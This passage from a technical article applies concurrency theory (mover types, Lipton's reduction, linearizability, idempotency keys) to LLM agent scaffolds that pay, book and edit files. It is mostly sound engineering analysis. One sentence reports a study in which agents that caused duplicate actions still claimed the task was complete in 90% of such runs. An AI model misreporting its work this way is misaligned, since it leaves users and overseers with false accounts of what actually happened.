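Each of Lipton's program steps has one outcome from a given state, while a model may return many different replies to the same prompt. Günther and colleagues use a definition that covers both cases. They represent a step as a relation, the set of all pairs of states in which the first can lead to the second. Writing R∘Q for "R, then Q", they say that R right commutes with Q if

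R∘Q ⊆ Q∘R.

In other words, every result of doing R and then Q must also be a possible result of doing Q and then R.

To apply this to inference, let Y(c) be the set of replies the model may return when the shared state is c. Assume that inference does not change the shared state and that the reply stays private until the scaffold acts on it. Suppose another process changes the shared state from c to c′.

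- If inference comes first, the two steps end with shared state c′ and any reply from Y(c).
- If the change comes first, they end with shared state c′ and any reply from Y(c′).

Inference can therefore move right past the change exactly when Y(c) ⊆ Y(c′), and left past it exactly when Y(c′) ⊆ Y(c). It is a right mover or a left mover only if the corresponding condition holds for every change that another process might make.

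No published work appears to state this condition for language models, but it follows directly from the definition. Gangamreddypalli, Enea and Qadeer (2026) use the same idea for memory reads in *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs*. In their proof, a read can move to the right of a write because any value it might return before the write is still valid afterwards.

If a proof allows the model to return any value of the permitted form, Y(c) is the same set for every c. Both inclusions then hold, so inference is a both-mover. How long inference takes doesn't matter, because the definitions don't involve time. Inference is also a both-mover if the possible replies depend only on the prompt, since the prompt is private and stays fixed once the scaffold has sent it.

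This can stop being true if we add a contract, which is an assumption about how the model behaves. For example, if a proof assumes that the model never requests more than the current balance c, then Y(c) contains the amounts from 0 to c.

| Change by another process | Can inference move right? | Can inference move left? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending lowers the balance from 100 to 40 | No, because the model may return 60 at a balance of 100 but not at 40 | Yes, because every amount up to 40 is also allowed at 100 |
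| A deposit raises the balance from 100 to 150 | Yes, because every amount up to 100 is also allowed at 150 | No, because the model may return 120 at a balance of 150 but not at 100 |

Inference is a left mover if other processes can only spend, a right mover if they can only make deposits, and a non-mover if they can do both. The contract makes the model look safer but makes the call harder to treat as one step.

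A contract about the private copy b, such as "the model never requests more than the balance it was shown", leaves inference a both-mover, because no other process can change b. But this contract is weaker, since b may be out of date by the time the scaffold pays. Developers who need the stronger contract can sometimes make inference a mover again by allowing more replies.

If the provider runs web searches during inference, we have to classify each search separately. Two searches are already two non-movers if the pages they search can change.

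### Classifying the budget agent

Suppose that two budget agents run the same code and that the proof lets the model return any nonnegative number.

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the balance into b | Non-mover | The other agent may write the balance just before or just after |
| Get m from the model | Both-mover | The prompt is private and m can be any permitted value |
| Compare m with b | Both-mover | Both numbers are private |
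| Pay m and write b − m | Non-mover | The other agent may read or write the balance just before or just after |

The sequence isn't reducible because the pattern allows only one non-mover, and the read and the write are both non-movers. If we chose the read as the commit step, the write would have to move left past the other agent's steps, and if we chose the write, the read would have to move right past them.

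The run that overspent shows why neither works. To put all of agent B's steps after agent A's, we would have to move B's read past A's write. B would then read 40 instead of 100, and its scaffold would reject the second payment. The swap changes the result, so it isn't allowed.

Lipton's theorem gives a sufficient condition for atomicity, so a sequence that doesn't fit the pattern may still behave as one step. But the budget agent's sequence is not atomic, because we already have a run that pays out 120, which no atomic version could do.

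Taking a lock separately for each access doesn't make a sequence of accesses atomic. *Types for Atomicity* (2008) describes a bank account with one method that reads the balance and another that sets it. Each method takes a lock, accesses the balance and releases the lock, so it is atomic by itself. A deposit calls the first method, adds the amount and calls the second. If n deposits of 1 interleave, the balance may rise by any number from 1 to n. This can happen because each call as a whole is a non-mover, and a deposit makes two of these calls.

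This program has no race condition: two processes never access the same variable at the same time with at least one of them writing. Flanagan and Qadeer (2003), in *A type and effect system for atomicity*, conclude that the absence of races is neither necessary nor sufficient to rule out errors caused by interaction between processes. Finding no races in a scaffold's code therefore doesn't show that the scaffold's model calls are atomic.

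Holding one lock for the whole sequence works. Flanagan and Freund analyse a function that takes a lock, copies a shared number, adds to the copy, writes it back, releases the lock and returns the result. Its steps are a right mover, three both-movers, a left mover and a both-mover, which fits the pattern. The drawback is that an agent would hold the lock during inference.

A step's class also depends on who else has access. Suppose only one agent can spend, and a human supervisor reads the balance but never changes it. Nobody else writes the balance, so the agent's read becomes a both-mover. The agent's last step is still a non-mover, because the supervisor may read the balance just before or just after it. The sequence now has one non-mover and is reducible, even though the code is the same.

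That result treats the payment and the balance update as a single step. If the scaffold pays first and updates the balance afterwards, and the supervisor can see both the payments and the balance, there are two non-movers again. The supervisor may look between the two steps and see a payment that the balance doesn't yet reflect.

### Checking the classes by machine

Once each step has a class, a program can check the pattern by combining neighbouring steps. The table follows Flanagan and Freund's rules, with the earlier part's class on the left and the later part's class at the top. "Error" means the combined sequence doesn't fit the pattern.

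| Earlier part | Then both-mover | Then right mover | Then left mover | Then non-mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-mover | Both-mover | Right mover | Left mover | Non-mover |
| Right mover | Right mover | Right mover | Non-mover | Non-mover |
| Left mover | Left mover | Error | Left mover | Error |
| Non-mover | Non-mover | Error | Non-mover | Error |

For the budget agent, the read, the inference and the comparison combine into a non-mover, and adding the final non-mover gives an error.

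A checker can also test the pattern while a program runs. Flanagan's *Dynamic Analysis for Atomicity* presents Atomizer, a tool that tracks two phases. It stays in the first phase through any right movers and both-movers, and enters the second at the first left mover or non-mover. Any right mover or non-mover after that is an error. Atomizer classifies data accesses by tracking which locks the program holds. A similar checker could go through an agent's log, but it would cover only the runs and steps recorded there.

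*Types for atomicity* describes a type system that checks code before it runs. Programmers mark blocks of code as atomic. If the program passes the check, every interleaved run has an equivalent run in which no other thread's instructions fall inside those blocks. This guarantee covers all runs, whereas a log can only reveal errors that occurred.

Verifying the classes themselves is harder. Civl, which Kragl and Qadeer (2021) describe in *The Civl Verifier*, proves properties of a concurrent program by simplifying it in stages and justifying each simplification. According to its documentation, programmers put every access to global variables inside atomic actions and normally give each action a mover type. To check that an action is a mover, a tool has to compare it with every action in the program, because any of them might run in another process. A program with 20 kinds of action has up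 to 400 ordered pairs to check, but each check involves only two actions.

Gangamreddypalli and colleagues extended Civl's method to atomic blocks that contain procedure calls, including recursive ones. They also show when running tasks one after another can replace running them in parallel. Their formal language lets a step choose among many values, so it can represent an arbitrary reply from a model. Someone would still have to translate the scaffold into Civl's language and describe everything other processes might do.

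Mover Logic, Flanagan and Freund's set of proof rules, lets the class of a step depend on the current state. For example, a programmer can declare that accessing a variable is a both-mover if the thread holds a certain lock and an error otherwise. In another example, only thread i may write entry i of an array, and other threads must hold a lock to read it. A scaffold could use a similar rule for files, where an agent's edits to a file are both-movers as long as an assignment table gives the file to that agent and nobody else accesses it.

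Such a rule must also hold while other processes run. Flanagan and Freund require that no thread's action can change the class of another thread's action. If an orchestrator can reassign a file while an agent is editing it, the agent's next edit may stop being a both-mover, so the rule is invalid.

No tool can check Lipton's original definition for every program, because the definition covers only computations that the program can reach. Farzan and Vandikas (2020), in *Reductions for Safety Proofs (Extended Version)*, point out that finding the reachable states is undecidable in general. They suggest this may be why the published uses of Lipton's method ignore context and require two steps to commute in every state, reachable or not.

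A tool that ignores context rejects some sequences that are atomic. Günther and colleagues describe a program that divides work between two threads and gives each a pointer to its own counter, so the threads never touch the same one. But the program assigns them while it is running, so an analysis of the code alone can't establish that the counters are different. An orchestrator that assigns a different file to each agent creates the same difficulty.

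These mistakes don't make a proof unsound, because it is always safe to classify a mover as a non-mover. Classifying a non-mover as a mover can make a proof unsound, and this is easy to do with agents because a tool can compare a step only with the other steps it has a record of. If a developer also has a shared file open in an editor and that isn't in the record, the tool may classify an agent's edit to the file as a both-mover when it is really a non-mover.

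## Checking that a call which has taken effect can finish

The mover pattern shows that the steps of a sequence can be brought together, but not that the sequence will finish. A scaffold can get stuck halfway because it is waiting for a lock, the provider is down or its machine has crashed. Lipton's theorem therefore requires, as a second condition, that every step after the first can always execute.

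### Two locks in opposite order

Lipton shows why with a program in which two processes share two locks, a and b. Each process repeats four steps forever.

| Step | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a | Take b |
| 2 | Take b | Take a |
| 3 | Release a | Release b |
| 4 | Release b | Release a |

If both processes execute step 1 before either reaches step 2, the first holds a and waits for b, while the second holds b and waits for a. Neither can continue, so they are deadlocked.

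Suppose we declare the first process's four steps atomic. The atomic step can execute only when both locks are free, and it leaves both free, so the first process never holds one lock while waiting for the other. The second process can then always get its second lock, and the program runs forever. We could prove that the atomic version never deadlocks, even though the real program can deadlock.

The first process's steps fit the mover pattern, because taking a lock is a right mover and releasing one is a left mover. The reduction fails only because "take b" can't always execute. Two coding agents would have the same problem if one locked a source file and then its test file, and the other locked them in the opposite order.

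Later in the same article, Lipton avoids the problem in another program by making a shorter sequence atomic. Three processes share the locks a, b and c, and take them in alphabetical order. One process takes b, takes c, releases b and then releases c. Its last three steps meet both conditions, because only releases follow "take c", and a release can always execute. Once these steps and the matching ones in the other process that uses c are atomic, c is free whenever a process needs it, so Lipton can drop it from the program. The same argument removes b, and the remaining program clearly can't deadlock.

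### Before and after the commit step

Lipton's condition is too strict for most model calls. The scaffold usually reads something before it sends the prompt, so inference comes after the first step. Inference can't always execute, for example when another agent has used up the quota.

Cohen and Lamport allow a sequence to hang forever before its commit step. Once the sequence has taken that step, it must still be able to finish. Their proof pairs each moment of the real run with a state of the atomic version. Before the commit step, this is the state in which the sequence hasn't started. Afterward, it is the state in which the sequence has finished, which exists only if the sequence can finish.

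For safety properties, it is enough that from every state after the commit step, the process could finish the sequence using only its own remaining steps. It doesn't have to finish, so the proof still holds if the whole system stops just after the commit step.

Lipton's deadlocking program satisfies this weaker condition. We can choose the acquisition of each process's second lock as its commit step, since only releases follow, and the program deadlocks before either process reaches that step. Satisfying the weaker condition therefore doesn't rule out deadlock between agents, so we need a separate argument for that.

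### Why inference belongs before the commit step

If a proof allows arbitrary replies, inference is a both-mover, so the mover pattern would let us put it anywhere in the call. The completion condition rules out putting it after the commit step, because a scaffold can't force the model to answer. We could count errors and refusals as replies so that inference always returns something, but the remaining steps would then have to work after an error or refusal. Either way, nothing after the commit step should depend on a useful answer from the model. This rule applies Cohen and Lamport's completion condition, which they did not write with language models in mind.

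Compare two agents that pay invoices, where every payment needs a ledger entry that explains it.

The first agent asks the model for an amount and an explanation, saves both, pays, and writes the ledger entry. If the model fails, the agent pays nothing. If the scaffold crashes just after paying, it can restart and write the entry with the saved explanation.

The second agent pays an invoice, asks the model to explain the payment, and then writes the ledger entry. If the model fails, the payment has gone through but the ledger doesn't show it. If the scaffold uses the ledger to decide which invoices are unpaid, it may pay the same invoice again. A simple fix is to write a standard entry without the model, giving only the amount and the payee. The model can add an explanation later, in a separate call with its own commit step.

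Agents that write code often end up in the second agent's position by accident. A block of code might add an item to a shopping cart and create an address, then fail while placing the order. The first two changes have already taken effect, and the agent needs the model to write the code that finishes the task.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied such failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one call meant to change data. In 70.6% of these, the agent rewrote the code and made those calls again. They then examined 200 sampled failures, of which 143 had a confirmed partial change and a clear outcome. Recovery did harm in 30 of the 143, giving a weighted estimate of 24.6% for the rate of harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries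 repeated an action. The others deleted user data or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product.

The estimate has a wide range, from 15.6% to 34.4%, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app. Only 9 of the 200 sampled failures involve models from 2026. Some of the harm may also come from planning errors that the agent would have made without a failure.

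### Retrying and cancelling inference

If a failure occurs before the commit step and nothing outside the scaffold has changed, the scaffold can simply give up or try again. A retry may produce a different reply, but a proof that allows arbitrary replies already covers that.

Client libraries often retry requests without notifying the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Python SDK*, requests time out after 10 minutes by default, and the library retries them twice. If a reply takes longer than the limit to generate and the scaffold isn't streaming it, the client closes the connection before receiving anything and tries again. The model may therefore run three times for one call in the scaffold's code. This wastes money and quota but is otherwise harmless if the request only produces text. If the provider also runs tools that change data, each attempt may repeat the change.

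A scaffold can sometimes recover a lost reply instead of generating a new one. In OpenAI's background mode, the model keeps generating after the connection drops, and the scaffold can use the response's identifier to collect the result later. The scaffold must save that identifier to be able to find the response after a crash.

Closing the connection cancels an ordinary request, but a response created in background mode needs a separate cancellation request. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, this request works only for background responses. Cancelling twice is harmless. On a Microsoft forum, Jha (2025) reported cancelling a background response within a second and seeing its status change to "cancelled", then to "completed" a few minutes later, with the full output. This is a single user's report, but it is a reason not to assume that a cancelled request has stopped running tools.

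When a user presses stop, the scaffold should first check whether the call has passed its commit step. If not, it can stop immediately. If the payment has gone out, the scaffold should still write the ledger entry before it stops.

### When the outcome of an action is unknown

Retrying is more dangerous when the action changes something. If a payment request times out, the bank may have paid and the confirmation may have been lost, so the scaffold can't determine whether the call has taken effect.

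*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the service received the request, but the agent gets no response in time.
- **Delayed visibility:** the action worked, but a check soon afterwards still shows the old state.
- **Partial success:** only some of the intended changes happened.
- **Stale conflict:** the action failed because someone else changed the data after the agent read it.

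The article tests a wrapper around tool calls that checks the result before retrying. If the check shows the action worked, the wrapper reports success. If the action clearly didn't work, the wrapper tries again, and if the answer is uncertain, it waits and checks again. The check has to cover everything the action was meant to do, because a record may exist but lack half its fields.

The tests used Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create and activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. As the fault level rose, the chance of a timeout went from 5% to 20% to 35%, and the other failures also became more common. A baseline agent retried without checking. Each agent ran 25 times per task and fault level, for 300 runs in total.

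| Task | Fault level | Success without checking | Success with checking | Duplicates without checking | Duplicates with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
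| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six settings. The text describes all six reductions as statistically significant, but the p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking. The success rates don't always reflect duplicates either. Success in the customer task depends only on the customer's status and activation date, so a run that sent two welcome messages could still count as a success.

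A separate test compared three versions on the customer task. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%, compared with 80% and 20% for an agent that checked but never retried, and 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking, while each retry adds another chance of a duplicate.

### Why checking isn't always enough

Checking for the payment before retrying fails if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends a second request, and then both go through.

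*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking can't guarantee an action happens exactly once unless there is a limit on how long a request can be delayed. Suppose the agent always completes the task within time T of the timeout when a request is lost. To do this, it must send the request again within that time. Now suppose the request wasn't lost but takes effect after a delay δ, and changes take time λ to show up in checks. If δ is greater than T + λ, every check during that time gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends it again, and the action happens twice.

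If the delay has a known limit Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. In Li's simulations with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting up to an hour produced exactly one action in only 84% of runs.

An idempotency key solves the problem without waiting. The scaffold attaches a unique identifier to the request and reuses it for every retry. The service carries out at most one request with that key, so a delayed original and a retry can't both take effect. With the same long delays, offering keys on every action raised the share of runs without missing or duplicate actions to 92%, and the average run took under a minute of simulated time.

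Li's experiments covered 25,930 runs with nine models. Six frontier models, instructed to act exactly once, duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the confirmation was lost, because they usually checked before retrying. They produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice, in which case the agent saw no error. In 90% of the runs with duplicates, agents reported that they had completed the task.

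In these tests, automatic retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the client repeated actions before the model could check anything. Retrying by default is harmless when a request only generates text, but it can cause a double payment when the request pays an invoice.

Keys need support from the service. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment company saves the first result for each key and returns it for every repeat, even if that result was a server error. A server error doesn't prove that the request had no effect, so Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers not to retry with a new key until they know what happened to the original request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common format for sending keys over the web, but it was still a draft in October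 2026.

### Who should create the key

An idempotency key works only if the retry uses the same one, and a model may no longer have it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that transferred money through a simulated bank, which used these keys to detect duplicates. After a crash, the framework restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The model then created a different key, and the bank accepted the repeated transfer as new. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

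Li's agents did much better. When requests were delayed, they reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. They made up a new key in only two retries, and both caused duplicates. In another 56 retries the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. Li's agents probably did better because they could still see their original request, whereas restoring the agent in the other experiment erased its original request.

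Trofimov and Novikov also tried asking the model for identifiers, in a pilot with 17 failures and one small model. This didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new identifier when it rewrote the code.

The scaffold could instead calculate a key from the request's content. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched actions the task required in 30 of the runs they examined, such as adding a product to the cart again after emptying it. The wrapper in the study of verified tool calls calculates its key from the agent, the action, its content and the approximate time, so it could likewise give two intentional payments of the same amount the same key if they were made close together.

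The scaffold is safer if it creates a random key for each intended action and saves the key before sending the request. Creating the key uses only private data, so it can happen before the commit step, along with inference. The scaffold should also save the model's reply and anything else it needs to finish, since a crash erases whatever is only in memory.

### Recording and replaying responses

Durable execution does this systematically. The scaffold logs the result of each model call and tool call. After a crash, it reruns its code from the beginning but takes results from the log wherever they exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores agents this way, so they don't repeat their earlier actions.

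The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the scaffold never asks it the same question again. The rest of the scaffold does. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a faithful replay:

1. The task, code and settings are the same.
2. The scaffold's own code always does the same thing given the same inputs.
3. The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state.
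4. Before using a saved result, the scaffold checks that it belongs to the same request at the same point in the run.

Running tools in parallel can break these conditions. Restate, which makes software for durable execution, turns off the parallel tool calls built into agent frameworks because the calls may run in a different order during a replay. Developers can still run tools in parallel through Restate's own functions, which retry only the steps that failed.

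Durable execution still needs keys. If the scaffold crashes after the bank has paid but before the result reaches the log, the replay will send the payment again. The scaffold therefore has to log the key before it sends the payment.

A replay also restores old readings. Suppose a budget agent reads a balance of 100, receives a reply of 60, and crashes for an hour. The table shows what it should do when it restarts, assuming the payment and the balance update are separate steps.

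| Last event in the log | Has the call taken effect? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read a balance of 100 | No | Start again |
| Received the reply 60 | No | Start again with a new reading |
| Saved a key for the payment | Unknown | Find out whether the bank paid, or send the payment again with the same key |
| Received the bank's confirmation | Yes | Update the recorded balance |

In the second row, an ordinary replay would reuse the saved reply and approve a payment based on an hour-old balance. Nothing has happened yet, so it is better to discard the reply. The third row has a similar risk if the payment never went out, because sending it now would rely on the old balance.

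If the last step writes 40 as the new balance, it is safe to repeat, but it would erase any changes that other agents made during the hour. If it instead subtracts 60 from the current balance, it keeps their changes, but doing it twice would subtract 120, so that update needs a key as well.

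## Finding the instant at which the call takes effect

A call that fits the mover pattern takes effect at its commit step, but a call that doesn't fit may still behave as one step. Linearizability tests for this more directly, using only the call's start and end times, its input and its output. A call passes if the results are the same as if it had happened at a single instant between its start and its end.

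### Histories and real-time order

*Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) defines the property for objects, which are shared data that processes use only through a fixed set of operations. A queue, for example, has one operation that adds an item at the back and another that removes and returns the oldest item.

A history is a finite sequence of events. Each event is either an invocation, which starts an operation, or a response, which ends it and gives the result. Each process finishes one operation before it starts the next. In the real-time order, one operation precedes another if its response comes before the other's invocation. If neither precedes the other, they overlap, and the real-time order allows either to go first.

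A history is sequential if each operation ends before the next one starts. The object's sequential specification is the set of sequential histories that it allows. For a queue, these are the histories in which every removal returns the oldest item. A history in which every operation has finished is linearizable if there is an allowed sequential history with two properties:

- Each process performs the same operations in the same order and gets the same results.
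- If one operation precedes another in the original history, it also precedes it in the sequential one.

The instant at which an operation appears to take effect is its linearization point.

Herlihy and Wing illustrate this with a queue that starts empty. In the table, agents A and B use it to share tasks.

| Event | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts adding x | |
| 2 | | Starts adding y |
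| 3 | | Finishes adding y |
| 4 | Finishes adding x | |
| 5 | | Starts removing a task |
| 6 | | Gets x |
| 7 | Starts removing a task | |
| 8 | Gets y | |

B finishes adding y before A finishes adding x, yet x comes out first. This is acceptable because the two additions overlap. The sequential history "add x, add y, remove x, remove y" gives the same results and keeps the real-time order.

Suppose A finishes adding x before B starts adding y. While B is still adding y, A removes a task and gets y. Any equivalent sequential history has to add x before y, because of the real-time order, and add y before the removal that returns it. But then x is at the front of the queue when A removes a task, so A should have received x, and the history is not linearizable.

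### Operations that never finish

A history can end while some operations are still running. For example, a scaffold may crash after sending a payment request but before receiving the confirmation. We can't tell from the history whether such an operation has taken effect, so Herlihy and Wing let us either add a response, which means that the operation took effect, or leave the operation out. The history is linearizable if some combination of these choices works.

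Their published definition contained an error on this point. Let H be the original history, H′ the history with the added responses, and S the sequential one. The second condition should have required S to keep the real-time order of H′, but the prime mark was missing, so the condition covered only operations that finish in H. *Linearizability: A Typo* (Sela, Herlihy and Petrank, 2021) gives an example with a variable that starts at 0. One process reads 1 from it and finishes. Another process then starts writing 1, and the history ends before the write finishes. The printed definition lets us add a response to the write and place the write before the read, even though the read returned 1 before any process had tried to write it.

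With the prime restored, the write has to come after the read, and the history is not linearizable. Sela and colleagues believe that the error didn't invalidate any earlier paper, because the intended meaning was clear. The correction matters for agents because crashes and timeouts leave many operations unfinished. If a statement printed at 9:00 shows an unexplained payment, a request that an agent first sent at 9:05 can't have caused it, even if that request never received a response.

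A scaffold can also create a violation by recording a response too early. Suppose a payment request times out and the scaffold logs it as failed. The log now shows that the operation ended without paying any money. If the bank carries out the delayed request a minute later, the payment happens after the operation's recorded end, so the operation has no linearization point. The scaffold should leave the operation unfinished in the log until it can confirm whether the bank paid.

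### Where the instant lies in a model call

We can treat a model call as an operation that starts when the scaffold begins assembling the context and ends when it has finished applying the reply. Herlihy and Wing's definition of linearizability depends only on the order of events, so it applies equally to a call that lasts a minute, though Khan doubts that linearizability applies directly to agents and groups it with hardware models that assume operations of limited length and data accesses known in advance. The following cases apply Herlihy and Wing's definition to model calls.

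If a call uses only private input and changes nothing shared, it can take effect at any instant between its start and its end. An example is a call in which an agent rewrites a paragraph the user pasted into the chat.

If a call reads shared state once and then answers, it takes effect when it reads. For example, if the scaffold attaches the balance it read to the model's reply, and the specification requires this to be the current balance, the call takes effect when the scaffold reads the balance.

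| Time | Event | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The call starts | 100 |
| 12:00:05 | The scaffold reads the balance | 100 |
| 12:00:30 | Another agent spends 60 | 40 |
| 12:01:05 | The call ends and reports 100 | 40 |

The answer is out of date when the user receives it, but the call is linearizable, with 12:00:05 as its linearization point. Even an instantaneous call couldn't guarantee that the balance would still be 100 when the user read the answer.

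Suppose the user asks again at 12:02:00, and the scaffold reports the saved balance of 100 instead of reading the balance again. The spending finished before this call started, so it must come first in the sequential history. The balance is then 40, so the second call is not linearizable. A stale answer is acceptable if the read happened during the call, but it can fail the test if the value came from an earlier turn.

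This difference disappears if the balance appears only in the model's text and the proof allows the model to return anything. A model given the correct balance may still report a wrong one, so the specification allows both answers. The test can detect errors only in values that the specification restricts, such as a number that the scaffold itself copies.

### Calls that read and then write

In the budget run that overspent, both agents read 100 and each paid 60. The two calls overlap, so the real-time order allows either to go first, but in both sequential histories the second call has to refuse because only 40 would remain. The run's history is therefore not linearizable.

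A call that reads and then writes has a linearization point if nothing relevant changes in between. It can take effect at the write, because reading again at that moment would give the same result. Suppose the balance was 100 at the read, the model returns 60, and other agents finish their transactions before the write. Whether those transactions are relevant depends on what the call does.

| Balance just before the write | If the call writes 40 as the new balance | If the call subtracts 60 from the current balance |
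|---|---|---|
| 100 | Correct | Correct, leaving 40 |
| 150, after a deposit | Wrong, because it erases the deposit | Correct, leaving 90 |
| 70, after a payment of 30 | Wrong, because the balance should be 10 | Correct, leaving 10 |
| 40, after a payment of 60 | Wrong, because the call should have refused | Wrong, because the call should have refused |

The right-hand column assumes that the proof allows any reply from the model. With a balance of 70, the model might still have returned 60, and the scaffold would have approved it. If the call subtracts the amount, it only matters whether the current balance still covers that amount.

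A refused payment changes nothing, so it can take effect when the scaffold reads the balance, whatever happens later. The linearization point of the same code can therefore depend on the outcome. It is the read if the scaffold refuses, and the write if the scaffold pays and nothing relevant has changed.

Khan uses a different condition, called stale generation, to detect calls that act on outdated information. A call meets this condition if, after it reads an item and before it commits its own changes, another agent overwrites that item with a value different from the one the call read. In Khan's model, each agent reads everything at one moment and writes everything at another. If no call meets the condition, each one can take effect when it writes.

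But some calls that do meet the condition are still linearizable. In Khan's example, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June from shared state. While the model is drafting the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent then books a flight for 14 June. The result is the same as if the agent had booked before the user changed the date, so the call can take effect when it reads the date. The user has the wrong ticket, but making the call atomic wouldn't have prevented that.

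The answer changes if the user's app checks for existing bookings when it changes the date, and finds none. The call can't take effect at the read, because the app would then have found the booking. It can't take effect at the booking either, because the date had changed to 21 June by then. So the call has no instant at which it can take effect, even though the agent performed the same steps as before.

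The rates of stale generation that Khan reported therefore don't measure how often linearizability failed or how often the outdated value mattered. Khan found that the chance of a flagged mismatch changing the agent's decision ranged from 0% for an agent working independently to 100% for one that assessed information.

### Contexts that match no instant

A call that reads several items can fail the test even if it writes nothing. If a scaffold reads files one at a time while another agent edits them, the context can combine versions that were never on disk together, such as an old program file and its new test file. The model may then look for a bug that exists only in its context. If the specification requires the context to match the files on disk at some instant, such a call has no linearization point.

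*Atomic snapshots of shared memory* (Afek, Attiya and colleagues, 1993) describes a shared memory that solves this problem. Processes write to it one word at a time but can read all of it at a single instant. A scaffold that reads a folder file by file has no such guarantee.

A call can sometimes get a consistent snapshot by reading everything repeatedly until two successive readings match. *Specifying Concurrent Problems* (Castañeda, Rajsbaum and Raynal, 2015) uses this method in an algorithm where each process writes only once. If two successive readings match, everything in them was current at some instant between the end of the first and the start of the second. With n processes, at most n − 1 readings can reveal something new, so the algorithm always finishes.

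Files are harder because agents can edit them many times. A file might change and then change back between the two readings, so the scaffold should compare version numbers as well as contents. If other agents never stop editing, the scaffold may never get two matching readings. Even when it does, the context matches the files as they were at an instant before inference, and they may change before the agent acts.

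### Operations that take effect over an interval

Castañeda and colleagues also show that some useful operations have no single instant at which they take effect. One is write-snapshot, in which a process writes a value and gets back a set of the values written so far. Each process's set must include its own value, and of any two sets, one must contain the other.

Suppose agents P, Q and R use this operation to post findings on a shared board. P and Q start first. P sees the findings of P and Q, and finishes. R then starts, and Q and R both see all three findings before they finish. This meets both requirements, but has no linearization points:

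- Q can't take effect after P, because P saw Q's finding.
- R can't take effect after Q, because Q saw R's finding.
- R has to take effect after P, because P finished before R started.

Together, the first two conditions require R to take effect no later than P, which contradicts the third. Allowing several operations to take effect at the same instant doesn't remove the contradiction, because P and R never overlap.

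Interval-linearizability lets an operation take effect over an interval. Each step of the specification accepts a set of invocations and produces a set of responses, so an operation can start in one step and finish in a later one.

| Step | Agents that start | Agents that finish, and what they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | P sees P and Q |
| 2 | R | Q and R see P, Q and R |

Ordinary linearizability is the special case in which each step contains a single operation that starts and finishes there.

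When a scaffold reads the context file by file, an interval specification could require only that the version it read of each file was current at some time during the call. The mixture of an old program and new tests satisfies this. A proof based on this specification describes the scaffold accurately, but it has to work for every mixture the specification allows.

We can also split the operation in two and give each half its own linearization point. Castañeda and colleagues point out that other operations can then happen between the halves, which may change what the object can do. If we split the budget call into a read and a payment based on that reading, the new specification allows both agents to read 100 before either pays, so we can no longer use it to prove that they don't overspend.

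### What linearizability guarantees

*Abstraction for Concurrent Objects* (Filipović, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2009) proves that if an object is linearizable, programs that use it will behave as if its operations were atomic.

Let C be the real object and A a simpler version of it, such as one with atomic operations. C observationally refines A if, for every client program and starting state, any final values of the program's variables that are possible with C are also possible with A. If the client's threads share at least one variable outside the object, C observationally refines A exactly when C is linearizable with respect to A.

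If the threads share nothing except the object, a weaker condition called sequential consistency is enough. It requires a valid sequential execution in which each thread performs the same operations in the same order with the same results, but operations by different threads need not keep their real-time order. In the remembered balance example, the agent's second answer of 100 is sequentially consistent but not linearizable, because we can place both answers before the other agent's spending only if we ignore real-time order.

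This is harmless if nobody can tell which happened first. But suppose the other agent posts "payment complete" in a shared chat and the user then asks for the balance. The chat acts as the shared variable, and an answer of 100 is visibly wrong. Most agents share something like a chat, a log or a user who talks to both, so linearizability is usually the condition to check.

To apply the theorem, we treat the model call as an operation on an object, and the programs that use the object as its clients. Filipović and colleagues assume that clients reach the object only through its operations. Many agent systems violate this assumption. For example, a developer may correct the recorded balance by hand, or an agent with a shell may read a file that a tool is still writing. The theorem then doesn't cover what those people and agents see, even if every call made through the tools is linearizable.

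The theorem also assumes that the object never calls back into the client, as a payment tool would if it requested confirmation from the agent halfway through. It compares only the final values of completed runs, so a program could still hang with C but not with A. It covers which results are possible, but not their probabilities.

### Locality and its limit

Herlihy and Wing prove that a history is linearizable exactly when, for each object, the part involving that object is linearizable. They call this property locality. One team can therefore verify a payment service and another a calendar service, and agents can use both without anyone checking the combination. Sela and colleagues show that locality fails for the definition with the missing prime but holds for the corrected one.

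Sequential consistency isn't local. Herlihy and Wing show this with two queues, p and q, both initially empty:

1. A adds x to p.
2. B adds y to q.
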